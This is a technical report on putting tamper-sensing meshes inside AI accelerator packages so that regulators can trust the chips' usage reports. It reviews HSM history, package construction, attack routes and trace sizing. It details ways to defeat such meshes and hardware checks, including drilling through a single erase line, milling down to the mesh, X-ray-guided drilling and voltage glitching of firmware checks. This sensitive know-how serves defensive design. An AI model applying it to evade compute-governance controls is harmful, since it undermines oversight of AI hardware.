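# Tamper-sensing meshes inside AI accelerator packages

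## What tamper-sensing meshes do and how an AI accelerator package is built

A tamper-sensing mesh is a pattern of conductive traces that covers a surface and connects to a measuring circuit. Drilling, cutting or grinding through the surface breaks a trace or shorts two together, and the circuit detects the change. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have put such meshes in the enclosures of hardware security modules (HSMs), which are computers built to keep cryptographic keys secret even from someone who holds the device. More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed the same kind of protection for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. They want regulators or treaty partners to be able to trust an accelerator's reports about its own use, even though the data centre's owner may have reasons to falsify them.

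A mesh could enclose a rack, a server tray or a circuit board. The smallest enclosure under discussion is the accelerator package, the assembly that joins the silicon dies to the circuit board. A package gives off far more heat than an HSM and has far more external electrical connections, so experience with HSMs only partly applies.

### How an HSM detects an intruder

A mesh protects a device only when combined with a monitor and a tamper response. The monitor sits inside the enclosed space and continuously measures the mesh's traces, and the tamper response is whatever the device does when a reading is wrong. An HSM responds by erasing its keys, which is called zeroization. It keeps the keys in memory that needs power to retain its contents, so it can erase them quickly. A battery powers both this memory and the monitor while the host machine is off, because otherwise an attacker could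 unplug the module and drill into it undetected.

Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes how manufacturers arrived at this arrangement in stages. Early modules ran the power line of the key memory through switches on the lid, so that opening the lid destroyed the keys. Attackers cut through the casing instead. Manufacturers later set the core of the device in hard, opaque epoxy (potting), but a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and put a probe on one of the chips. The mesh was meant to stop this. In IBM's µABYSS system of the mid-1980s, it consisted of thin nichrome wire wound loosely through the epoxy. An attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away, leaving the wires exposed but intact, and then bridge them with shunts. IBM moved on to printed membranes. It potted the membrane in its 4758 module in a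 chemically similar material, so that someone cutting in had trouble finding the conductors. Anderson and his students attacked the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. They did find commands in its banking software that leaked keys, which a mesh could not have prevented.

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) examined two commercial products with very different meshes in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. One was IBM's 4765 coprocessor, whose whole module was wrapped in an envelope from the materials company GORE. The envelope was a flexible polymer sheet with traces printed on four layers and opaque resin around it. The researchers pulled a piece apart and found diagonal traces on layers 1 and 2, with gaps between them. On layers 3 and 4 the traces ran in zigzags and were wider than their spacing. Those on layer 3 lay exactly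 along the gaps in layer 4, which left no visible opening. On the most sensitive layer the traces were at most 300 µm apart. A monitor measured the resistance of the traces. The layout varied between units, so an attacker could not learn it by practising on another one. The material was also deliberately weak, and separating the layers tore the traces. Immler and colleagues describe this type of envelope as discontinued.

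HP's Atalla module was much simpler. Two covers pressed on the circuit board from either side, and prying them apart released the pressure and opened several contacts. The mesh in the covers had tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, so a drill thinner than 1 mm could pass between them. The tracks formed a single loop with one input and one output, which ruled out a randomised layout. One version of the module still reached level 4, the same rating as IBM's and the highest in the US government standard FIPS 140-2. It apparently differed from HP's level 3 version only in that it also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. A buyer can therefore infer little from the certificate about how fine the mesh is, and the same caution applies to proposals that only ask for a mesh "to FIPS standards".

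The battery makes both designs awkward to ship and store. Manufacturers arm the monitor at the factory, so it has to survive transport, typically in insulated boxes with gel packs. The 4765 had an operating range of only +10 °C to +35 °C. Static memory below about −20 °C keeps its contents for several seconds after losing power, so an attacker who freezes a module might cut in and recover the keys. The better modules have temperature alarms to prevent this, but aircraft holds can fall to −40 °C, and Anderson reports buying modules on eBay that arrived dead.

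Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue for dropping the battery and using a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure with random manufacturing variations that a circuit measures to derive a key. In the cover that Immler and colleagues built, these variations are in the capacitances between mesh traces. Damage changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer derive the key that decrypts its data.

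### From solder balls to cold plate

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, presented in detail at the CES trade fair in 2026, is a good example of current construction. Solder balls on the underside join the package to the server's circuit board. The substrate, a multilayer organic board that carries power and signals, lies above the solder balls. The interposer, a layer with much finer wiring, sits on the substrate, and the dies sit on the interposer. Underfill, a filled epoxy, occupies the gaps around the solder joints beneath the interposer and the dies.

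*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a package with two large compute dies, smaller chiplets for input and output, and eight stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A two-piece metal lid covers them, spreads their heat and helps keep the package flat. Gold plating protects the lid from corrosion by the liquid metal that conducts heat from it to the cold plate, a block with coolant running through it. Unlike the previous generation's B200 and B300 packages, Rubin also has a stiffener against warping.

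The layers below the dies have changed less. TechInsights' teardown *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) shows two compute dies and eight HBM stacks on TSMC's CoWoS-L. CoWoS-L replaces the single silicon interposer of Nvidia's earlier packages with a layer containing small silicon bridges. The bridges carry the dense wiring between neighbouring dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

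Exact package dimensions are hard to find. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* reports that Rubin's heat spreader appears about as large as Blackwell's but that the size of the package is unclear. The table gives the nearest available figures. Two come from a conference round-up, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), and one comes from an independent slide deck, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*.

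| Part or property | Figure | Product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | about 800 mm² each, two per package | Nvidia B200 | *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* |
| Interposer | 3.3 reticles, about 2,800 mm² | TSMC test vehicle with eight HBM stacks | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Whole package | 70 × 105 mm | Intel Granite Rapids-AP, a server CPU | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Heat output | up to 2,300 W | Nvidia Rubin | Chu and colleagues |

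A reticle here means the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 mm². TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* gives sizes of 3.3 reticles for Blackwell and four for Rubin, apparently for the interposer. The article wrongly calls Blackwell a monolithic chip, so its numbers may be unreliable too. If Rubin's package is about as large as Intel's, its top and bottom each measure about 7,350 mm² and its perimeter is 350 mm. Each face would be a little over a third the area of the 140 × 140 mm cover that Immler and colleagues built, so area alone should not be a problem for a mesh designer.

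Fine wiring is also available. Ahmad and colleagues describe an organic interposer from Marvell with traces 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart, compared with 300 µm for the GORE envelope. However, memory connections already need such wiring, which leaves less for a mesh. Samsung expects HBM4E, a coming generation of memory, to need perhaps twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E.

### Where an intruder could enter

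An attacker who starts from above removes the cold plate and the lid, exposing the backs of the dies. This side is plain silicon because the transistors face the interposer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is a study of hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. It lists laser probing and microscopic needles as ways to read a chip's registers and internal buses.

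Cooling also leaves the least tolerance for an extra layer at the top of the package. Ahmad and colleagues report a TSMC experiment in which, with coolant flowing at one to two litres per minute, a package with a lid could dissipate 1.9 to 2.3 kW and one without a lid 2.5 to 3.0 kW. A third variant, in which coolant ran directly over tiny pillars formed on the backs of the dies, could dissipate 5.3 kW at eight litres per minute. Removing the lid to improve cooling would leave designers without an obvious place for a mesh.

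An attacker can cut in from the side, between the lid and the substrate, and reach the memory stacks and the edge of the interposer without going through the top or bottom of the package. A mesh in the lid alone would not detect this cut. To attack from below, the attacker first detaches the package from the board and then drills up through the substrate. No mesh can cover the underside completely, because every solder ball needs a conductor that leads inside.

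An attacker can also exploit those conductors without cutting anything. After replacing a chip's firmware, the attacker disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the firmware's signature. On an unprotected chip, the check may pass. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on such checks. Because the mesh stays intact, detection has to come from voltage sensors or from the design of the chip itself.

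### The case for a boundary at the package

A security boundary works best where little unprotected information crosses it. In an accelerator, the heaviest traffic runs between the compute dies and the HBM, and all of it stays inside the package. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that in 2025 attackers reached server memory on separate modules by probing its bus. With a key obtained through one such attack, TEE.fail, they could read protected data while the machine still passed attestation.

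Encryption could in principle protect HBM traffic without any enclosure, but it would use some of the chip's computing capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much for Nvidia's older H100. They assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, multiply this by the bandwidth, and divide by the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations that the chip can perform per second. Encrypting the HBM traffic at 3 TB/s would take about 11% of the chip's capacity. The links between accelerators would take about 3%, and the slower PCIe connection, which leads towards the wider network, about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might reduce the load, but they still support keeping the memory inside a protected boundary and encrypting only the lower-bandwidth traffic that leaves it.

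Vendors have begun to encrypt those outgoing streams. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, encrypts every bus across its GPUs, its CPUs and the links between them, though a trade-press report can't replace a security analysis. Chu and colleagues also describe the rack's CPU memory as sitting in sockets on the circuit board, where a mesh in the accelerator package would not protect it.

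### What governance proposals ask of an enclosure

The idea of a mesh for AI hardware goes back at least to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which lists a FIPS 140-style active mesh among the ways to detect tampering and disable the chip. The memo places the mesh in the chassis, well outside the package.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) develop the proposal further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each accelerator, or several together, in an enclosure with all its memory and a guarantee processor, an auditable chip that monitors the accelerator's work and signs statements about it. Tampering would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and could also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing fuses. The detection and response circuits would stay separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger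 them remotely.

How much of this a given agreement needs depends on whether it requires tamper evidence or tamper response. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls a measure tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. A seal is a familiar example. A tamper-respondent device acts when it detects an attack, as an HSM does when it erases its keys.

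Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient when a developer only has to account for past computations, since tampering with many devices would be discovered. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but it does need inspectors. Promises about future use are harder to secure, because a party that no longer minds being discovered could break open its accelerators and keep using them. To prevent this, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker bypasses the controls.

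An HSM exists to protect its keys, so it can respond to tampering by erasing them. That is not enough for this purpose, because an accelerator can still compute without its keys. A designer could encrypt the firmware under a key that is erased on tampering, so that the chip cannot start again. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, who would need to obtain the firmware only once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, to get all of the devices working again.

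Their study leaves the size of the enclosure open, from a single chip to a rack or an entire data centre. A chip-level enclosure has less surface to attack and can be installed early in the supply chain. Tampering with the logic inside it would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which removes and deposits material at microscopic scale. Petrie and Aarne would still like a larger enclosure around it to keep such equipment away from the chip. Larger enclosures are easier to deploy, but a single break-in gives access to every accelerator inside. The more accelerators an enclosure contains, the more likely it is that some part will fail and need service.

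The main drawbacks of the chip-level option are deployment time and heat. Changes inside the package require the manufacturer's help, and Petrie and Aarne guess that adding them to all leading designs would take one to four years. Including the time for older chips to fall out of use, they estimate that the modified accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development. An enclosure layer between the chip and the cold plate would also have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. They considered chips of up to 1,200 W, and Rubin's maximum is nearly twice that.

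One of the quicker routes in the same study puts the guarantee processor in the network interface controller, a separate component that connects the accelerator to the rest of the data centre. A mesh in the accelerator package would not protect that controller. The mesh is better suited to designs that put the guarantee processor on the compute die or on a chiplet beside it.

It is still uncertain how strong such an enclosure could be. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They still thought nation-state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, and that adapting it to chips that draw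 hundreds of watts may take a lot of work.

There appears to be no public example of an accelerator that ships with a mesh in its package. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because makers of tamper protection disclose little about their products. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) also suggests that none exists, since it still lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions.

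## Deciding the smallest hole the mesh must detect

Before choosing a material or position for the mesh, a designer has to set its detectable hole diameter, which is the diameter of the smallest hole that must sever at least one trace wherever an attacker makes it. This diameter determines how narrow and closely spaced the traces have to be, and therefore which manufacturing processes can produce them. The usual value for enclosures around circuit boards is 300 µm. The reasons for that value concern payment terminals and HSMs, which often have several millimetres of space under the cover, much more than an accelerator package has.

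### From trace width to hole diameter

A hole severs a trace only if it removes the trace's full width. If a sliver of metal remains, current still flows.

Consider one layer of parallel traces of width w, separated by gaps of width s. The worst case for the defender is a hole whose edge lies just inside a trace and leaves a sliver of it. To be certain of severing something, the hole has to extend across the rest of that trace, the gap, and the whole of the next trace. The detectable hole diameter d is therefore

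d = w + s + w = 2w + s

If traces and gaps are equally wide, this is 3w. A hole narrower than s can pass between two traces without touching either.

A second layer can close the gaps. If its traces lie exactly over the gaps in the first layer, a hole that leaves a sliver of one trace runs straight into the next trace, in the other layer. It then needs a diameter of only 2w to sever one. The same reasoning gives a formula for n evenly staggered layers:

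d = w + (w + s)/n

Extra layers bring d closer to w but never below it, because a hole narrower than a trace cannot sever it.

| Trace and gap width | One layer (3w) | Two staggered layers without gaps (2w) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 µm | 450 µm | 300 µm |
| 100 µm | 300 µm | 200 µm |
| 25 µm | 75 µm | 50 µm |
| 10 µm | 30 µm | 20 µm |

The traces and gaps need not be equal in width. In a single layer with 300 µm from the start of one trace to the start of the next, traces of 150 µm give a detectable diameter of 450 µm, and traces of 50 µm give 350 µm. The thinner traces are better by this measure, but they leave gaps of 250 µm, through which a fine drill could pass without touching a trace.

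Immler and colleagues used 100 µm traces and gaps in their cover. Some makers of flexible circuit boards offered traces as narrow as 25 µm, but over the cover's large area, the finer pattern would have had more breaks and shorts from etching, lowering the yield and raising the cost. A package has less area to cover, so finer traces may be more practical there.

The formulas assume a round hole and a monitor that detects only a complete break. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) describes a monitor that also detects when someone touches an unbroken trace with an oscilloscope probe or solders to it. The round-hole assumption is more dangerous, because a thin saw cut parallel to the traces can run the whole length of a gap without touching metal. A mesh that has to detect blades as well as drills therefore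 needs traces in at least two directions.

### Where the 300 µm figure comes from

Immler and colleagues support the 300 µm figure with a certification rule, the products then on sale, and the tools an attacker could buy.

The rule comes from the payment card industry, whose test requirements for terminals specify a width and separation of 6 mil for the active traces of an enclosure's mesh. A mil is a thousandth of an inch, so 6 mil is about 150 µm, and two staggered layers of such traces detect a 300 µm hole. A single layer built to the same rule would be guaranteed to detect only holes of about 450 µm or larger. The industry releases the test requirements only under a non-disclosure agreement, so the quotation in this one paper is the main public evidence for the number. The 6 mil figure is a "minimum" in the quotation, although finer traces would detect smaller holes. Immler and colleagues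 evidently read it as the coarsest mesh that passes.

Immler and colleagues cite the GORE envelope from IBM's module and infer that it detects holes of about 300 µm because its traces and gaps are about that wide. This inference is loose, because two staggered layers with 300 µm traces and gaps would guarantee detection only of holes at least 600 µm wide, although the envelope's extra layers and resistance monitoring may have let it detect smaller ones. The maker of another housing advertised detection of 500 µm drills. Immler and colleagues knew of no commercial mesh finer than needed to detect 300 µm holes.

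The tip of a microprobing needle is only about 1 µm wide, but it is very short. The shaft behind it is several millimetres long and, in the paper's example, 500 µm thick. The hole has to be slightly wider than the shaft, since nobody inserts a needle at exactly 90°. Lasers tend to make cone-shaped holes that are wider at the top. Even if a laser could drill a hole no wider than it is deep, it would need a hole at least 243 µm across to get through the paper's 243 µm cover. The paper makes no claim about solvents, which were outside its authors' expertise.

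Many devices in use have much coarser meshes. *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, which Götte presented under the name jaseg at the Gulaschprogrammiernacht hacker meeting in June 2026, surveyed about 30 devices. Most of the meshes were made with ordinary rigid or flexible circuit-board processes and had features of 0.5 mm or larger. If traces and gaps are both 0.5 mm, one layer is guaranteed to detect a 1.5 mm hole, and two staggered layers a 1 mm hole. Götte also concluded that silkscreen printing, which is used for keyboard membranes, can produce meshes at least as secure as most of those he examined. The 300 µm figure is thus close to the best that enclosure makers have sold, and well ahead of common practice.

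### How much protection depth gives

An attacker who makes a hole in the cover still has to reach something behind it. In the device that Immler and colleagues built, the surface of the cover was 7.4 mm from the circuit board. They use a rule of thumb that a micro-drill can cut to a depth of about 15 times its diameter. A drill therefore needs a diameter of at least 7.4/15 ≈ 0.5 mm to reach the board, so a mesh that detects 0.3 mm holes has some margin.

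Better drills have reduced that margin. In *Development of a micro drill bit with a high aspect ratio*, Fu, Li and Guo (2010) presented a 0.3 mm drill with a flute 7.2 mm long, 24 times its diameter. Their employer, the Shenzhen drill maker Jinzhou, now sells a 0.2 mm drill that cuts 10 mm deep, 50 times its diameter, according to the local government news site Longgang Government Online. The article is promotional, and a drill that works well in circuit boards may snap in hard resin or metal. But if the figures are right, this drill could cross the 7.4 mm and reach the board through a hole narrower than 300 µm. Jinzhou makes it for the thick circuit boards in AI servers, so demand for accelerators is also improving the tools available for attacking them.

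A package is thin enough that a small drill can reach deep into it even under the old rule. The thickness of Nvidia's Rubin package does not appear to be public, so this rough calculation assumes 4 to 5 mm from the solder balls to the top of the lid, including 1.5 mm of substrate. At a depth-to-diameter ratio of 15 to 1, a 0.3 mm drill reaches 4.5 mm, through most or all of the package. A 0.1 mm drill reaches 1.5 mm, enough to go through the substrate.

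The total thickness may overstate the protection. An attacker can first mill away everything outside the mesh with a wide tool, stop just short of the traces, and use a fine drill only for the rest. What matters is then the distance h from the mesh to the target. If drills can cut to A times their diameter, the thinnest one that reaches the target has a diameter of

d = h/A

and the mesh has to detect holes of that size. With 1.5 mm between mesh and target, this gives 100 µm at a ratio of 15, about 60 µm at 24, and 30 µm at 50. If the mesh lies only 0.5 mm from the target, the requirement tightens to about 33 µm even at a ratio of 15. A mesh in the outermost layer of the substrate can therefore be coarser than one deep inside it, which is a good reason to place it as far out as the solder pads allow.

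The contacts of the memory stacks suggest a stricter limit. The spacing of HBM's microbumps, the tiny solder joints under each stack, is usually given as about 55 µm. On a square grid, a 300 µm hole would cover more than twenty of them. To rule out any hole wide enough to remove a single contact and its surroundings, the mesh would have to detect holes of 55 µm, which needs traces of about 18 µm in one layer or 27 µm in two.

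Few attackers would gain much from tapping one contact. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines and an HBM4 stack has 2,048. To read the memory traffic, an attacker has to tap a large share of them at once, so the opening will probably be much wider than the contact spacing. The spacing matters more for a line that controls something on its own, but a designer can route such lines away from the edge of the stack.

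### What the attacker wants to do

Immler and colleagues explain that certification evaluators award points for the whole effort of exploiting a device, which passes if the total is high enough. A hole alone therefore does not count as a successful attack. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS POI Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 6* (2020) likewise warn that cutting or drilling alone rarely shows that a terminal is secure, and that laboratories must also try to get around the switches, meshes and tamper circuits.

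The required effort varies with the attacker's aim. Under the council's rules for payment terminals, spying on a PIN as the customer types it must take at least 26 points of effort, with at least 13 of them from carrying out the attack rather than working it out. Getting customers to enter their PIN at the wrong moment must take at least 18 points per device. A specification for accelerators would also need different thresholds for different aims.

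To read a key, the attacker needs access to a working circuit. Immler and colleagues expect that getting this access through an enclosure takes several 300 µm holes or a single hole 3 to 6 mm wide, because the attacker has to strip the casing off a chip before probing it. In an accelerator package, the back of the compute die is already bare silicon under the lid, so the attacker can skip that step. Petrie and Aarne point out that even a key derived from a PUF is exposed to needles and lasers while the chip uses it.

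A small hole still limits how tightly a laser can be focused on the chip. Through a straight hole 0.3 mm wide and 3 mm deep, light can reach the centre of the bottom only from within about 3° of vertical. At an infrared wavelength of 1.1 µm, the smallest spot is then about 13 µm across, far too coarse to pick out one register on a modern chip. Admitting light from within 30° of vertical would take a hole about 3.5 mm wide. Lowering a miniature lens into the hole or milling the lid thinner beforehand would weaken this limit. Detecting 0.3 mm holes is probably sufficient against laser probing through an otherwise intact lid. If an attacker takes the lid off, the mesh has to detect the removal itself.

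To alter a signal, an attacker must make contact with a particular conductor and hold it at a false value, for example to keep an alarm line reading normal. The attacker has to get a needle or wire into the package without disabling the surrounding circuits. The 500 µm needle shaft is one guide to the hole size, but a thin insulated wire could fit through a much smaller hole. O'Gara and colleagues note that advanced packaging can make specific security features harder to find and target, which would force attackers to open more of the package.

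Disabling a control can require a smaller hole than any other attack. If a single connection carries the command to erase keys or blow fuses, drilling through it is enough to block the command. Nothing has to go into the hole afterwards, so the argument that a 300 µm hole is too narrow to work through doesn't apply. Immler and colleagues regard a hole by itself as having no practical significance, which is reasonable for a device whose secrets stay encrypted until the cover passes its checks. The same can't be assumed for an accelerator that keeps computing after someone has cut the right connection. Designers can reduce the danger by duplicating such connections or by making the accelerator stop when a regular signal fails to arrive.

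The smallest hole the mesh must detect also depends on how openly the attacker acts. An attacker who wants to pass inspection benefits from small holes because they are easier to hide and repair. One who no longer minds being discovered can tear off the lid, and then the speed of the tamper response matters more than how fine the mesh is.

### One accelerator or thousands

If all accelerators share a key, breaking into one is worth a great deal because the attacker could then forge reports for the whole fleet. The design should not rely on an affordable mesh to prevent that. If each accelerator has its own key, a data centre that wants to hide a large training run has to repeat the attack on thousands of packages.

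The cost of attacking N packages is roughly I + N × E, where I is the cost of developing the method and E is the cost of applying it once. Development usually destroys several devices, as Immler and colleagues expect, but this loss hardly matters when spread over a large fleet. The hole diameter mainly affects E. Suppose one skilled person needs a working day per package. Ten thousand packages would then take forty people about a year, which a state could easily afford. But if 1% of the attempts set off the mesh, the campaign would produce about a hundred alarms. For an agreement that relies on inspectors, those alarms probably matter more than the labour.

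A mesh can also catch holes below its guaranteed diameter. For a hole of diameter x, where x lies between w and d, the chance of severing a trace at a random position is

p = (x − w)/(d − w)

With two staggered layers of 150 µm traces, d is 300 µm, and a 200 µm hole severs a trace one time in three. An attacker who drilled one such hole at a random position in each of ten packages would escape detection in all ten less than 2% of the time.

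A careful attacker would choose where to drill. Immler and colleagues could see their mesh in X-ray images even through a solid copper layer. With such an image, the attacker only has to place the hole within (d − x)/2 of the best position, here ±50 µm, which a good drilling machine can do repeatedly. If the layout differs between units, the attacker must image and align each package separately, which raises E. The guaranteed diameter is still the right figure to specify, because it holds even against an attacker who knows exactly where the traces are.

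O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-proof protection as making tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. No mesh in the table meets that standard, since a focused ion beam can make holes only a few micrometres wide. But the beam removes material slowly, so an attacker would normally grind or mill away most of the package above the target first. A mesh can detect that wider excavation if it lies outside the material that must be removed.

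### A specification for each face

The smallest hole the mesh must detect differs for the top, sides and underside, because their targets lie at different distances. The figures below assume that each accelerator has its own key and that the attacker can buy ordinary precision drills, which Immler and colleagues describe as easily available down to 100 µm.

| Face | Attack that sets the limit | Detectable hole | Trace and gap, one layer | Trace and gap, two staggered layers |
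|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, most of the area | Laser or needle access to the dies | 300 µm | 100 µm | 150 µm |
| Top, above the guarantee processor and monitor | Drilling to disable a control | 100 µm | 33 µm | 50 µm |
| Sides | Drilling inwards to the memory stacks | 200 µm | 67 µm | 100 µm |
| Underside, between the solder pads | Drilling up through the substrate | 100 µm | 33 µm | 50 µm |

Distance gives almost no protection at the top, because a mesh on the underside of the lid would lie a fraction of a millimetre from the silicon, and an attacker could mill the lid down to the mesh. The 300 µm value therefore depends on how much room a laser or needle needs, and it applies only where a single small hole does no serious harm. Above the guarantee processor, the monitor and the wiring that triggers the tamper response, drilling alone can do harm, so the mesh there must detect a hole made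 by the thinnest drill that is easy to buy. Refining the mesh only in these areas should cause fewer manufacturing defects than refining all of it.

A drill has the farthest to travel when it enters from the side. With a package 70 mm wide and a square interposer of 2,800 mm² in the middle, about 8.5 mm separates the edge of the package from the nearest edge of the interposer. The table gives 200 µm for the sides because Jinzhou's 0.2 mm drill is long enough to cross that distance. Without that drill, 300 µm would have been safe, since a drill would need to be almost 0.6 mm thick at a length-to-diameter ratio of 15 to 1, or about 0.35 mm at 24 to 1. The 200 µm figure assumes a mesh on the outer face of the stiffener ring. A mesh on the inner face would need finer traces, because the ring's width would no longer count toward the distance. A thin blade pushed between the lid and substrate is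 an equal danger here, so at least some of the traces should run vertically, across its path.

On the underside, a threshold of 100 µm suits a 0.1 mm drill, which can reach through 1.5 mm of substrate. Rarer tools could make holes too small to detect at that threshold. Longgang Government Online claims that Jinzhou is one of only two companies in the world able to make drills as thin as 10 µm. A drill that thin cannot be expected to cut to 50 times its diameter, but a designer who wanted to allow for that ratio in the same substrate would need to detect 30 µm holes, using 10 µm traces in one layer or 15 µm traces in two. These values apply only between the solder pads, where no conductor leads inwards.

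Protection outside the package could justify a larger minimum hole size. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes a method of measuring how radio waves travel between two antennas inside a server. In earlier tests on a complete 19-inch server, it detected needles less than a millimetre thick. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of the prototype had used only metallic probes. If such a sensor proved reliable against other tools, an attacker would have to defeat it before starting on the package, and 300 µm might then be enough on the sides. The case for 100 µm on the underside would remain, because the attacker can unsolder the package and work on it elsewhere.

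## Routing a mesh through the package substrate

The underside of the package needs a mesh that detects holes of about 100 µm, and the substrate is the natural place for it. Substrate manufacturers already make traces much narrower than this requires. The several thousand conductors that run from the solder balls up to the dies are a harder problem, because each leaves an opening in the mesh.

### How manufacturers build a substrate

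A substrate starts as a core, a sheet of glass-reinforced resin with copper on both faces. Kyocera's *Package Substrate Solutions* (2024) gives the core's typical thickness as 400 to 1,600 µm. The manufacturer drills holes through the core, plates their walls with copper, fills them with resin and etches wiring into both faces. It then builds up thinner wiring layers on each side. For each layer, it laminates an insulating film over the previous one, burns small holes (vias) through the film with a laser, and forms copper in the vias and on the surface.

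Simmtech, a substrate maker, describes how the semi-additive process forms these traces. The manufacturer deposits a very thin film of copper over the whole surface and covers it with a resist that leaves only the trace pattern exposed. Electroplating thickens the exposed copper. The manufacturer then strips the resist and etches away the thin film between the traces. Most circuit boards are instead made with a subtractive process, which etches through the full thickness of the copper. The etchant also removes copper sideways, so the traces can't be as narrow.

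| Product | Size | Copper layers | Trace / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyocera roadmap to 2027, volume production | up to 120 × 120 mm | 10 on each side of the core | 8 / 8 µm |
| Kyocera roadmap to 2027, samples | up to 130 × 130 mm | 14 on each side of the core | 5 / 5 µm |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics' *High-Density Package Substrates for High-Integration Semiconductors* | about 110 × 110 mm, given as a requirement for high-performance computing | 20 in mass production, 22 as samples | 9 / 12 µm |
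| Flexible cover built by Immler and colleagues | 140 × 140 mm | 5 | 100 / 100 µm |

Wiring on the core is coarser. Kyocera's *Build-up Structure FC-BGA* gives minimum traces of 30 µm and gaps of 45 µm there, and AT&S's *IC Substrates* gives 50 µm for both, in copper 20 to 35 µm thick.

Build-up traces can therefore be about a tenth as wide as those in the flexible cover. But the finest dimensions on Kyocera's roadmap apply only under the dies and to traces at most 3 mm long. A mesh needs many metres of unbroken trace across the whole substrate, and the manufacturers' data sheets don't give defect rates for traces that long. Traces 20 µm wide with 30 µm gaps are a more cautious choice. By the single-layer formula, they detect holes of 2 × 20 + 30 = 70 µm, which leaves some margin below the required 100 µm.

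Manufacturers are also developing substrates with glass cores. According to Photonics Online (2026), glass stays flatter than organic material and allows smaller structures and larger packages. The market analyst TrendForce describes a glass-core substrate with 11 copper layers on each side. A flatter core should make it easier to align mesh layers, but glass substrates are only now approaching mass production.

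### Trace length and resistance

Consider a square substrate with sides of 70 mm and a mesh with 50 µm from the start of one trace to the start of the next. The length of trace is the area divided by this pitch:

L = (70 mm × 70 mm) / 0.05 mm = 98,000 mm = 98 m

If the traces are copper, 20 µm wide and 15 µm thick, their total resistance is

R = ρL/(wt) = (1.72 × 10⁻⁸ Ω·m × 98 m) / (20 µm × 15 µm) ≈ 5.6 kΩ

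An ordinary circuit can easily measure this resistance. But the resistance of copper rises by about 0.39% per degree, so warming the package from 20 °C to 80 °C would raise the reading to about 6.9 kΩ. The monitor has to tolerate that change while still detecting an attack.

Traces about as long as 98 m have already been made in the flexible cover, which has four times the area and four times the pitch. Immler and colleagues report that the cover has 256 sensor nodes with about 1,800 trace crossings each. At 0.2 mm between crossings, each of the two electrode layers contains about 92 m of trace. They had 115 of these covers made. The new difficulty in a substrate is that much smaller defects can break the trace.

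### Choosing the layer

A mesh close to the dies would have almost no room. *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite of 3D-IC Testcases* (2026) uses a spacing of about 110 µm for the connections between dies and an organic substrate. In Kyocera's process, each via needs a copper disc, or land, at least 85 µm wide. That leaves only 25 µm between neighbouring lands, but a 9 µm trace with a 12 µm gap on each side needs 33 µm. A slightly finer process could fit one trace, but the dies need the same space for power and signals. With a 2,800 mm² interposer, this crowded region takes up 57% of the example substrate.

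A mesh near the solder balls, which are typically about 1 mm apart, has much more space and is also farther from its target. The outermost copper layer holds the solder pads, so the best place is probably the next layer in, where only the vias from those pads get in the way. One disadvantage is that the solder joints strain the outer layers whenever the package heats and cools, and a trace that cracks from fatigue would set off a false alarm.

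A designer could avoid adding a layer by running mesh traces through unused areas of existing ones. This is cheap but protects little, because the mesh doesn't cover the occupied areas. For example, an attacker can drill through a power plane, a nearly continuous sheet of copper, and the remaining copper still carries the current. The unused areas are more useful for the wires that connect the mesh to its monitor.

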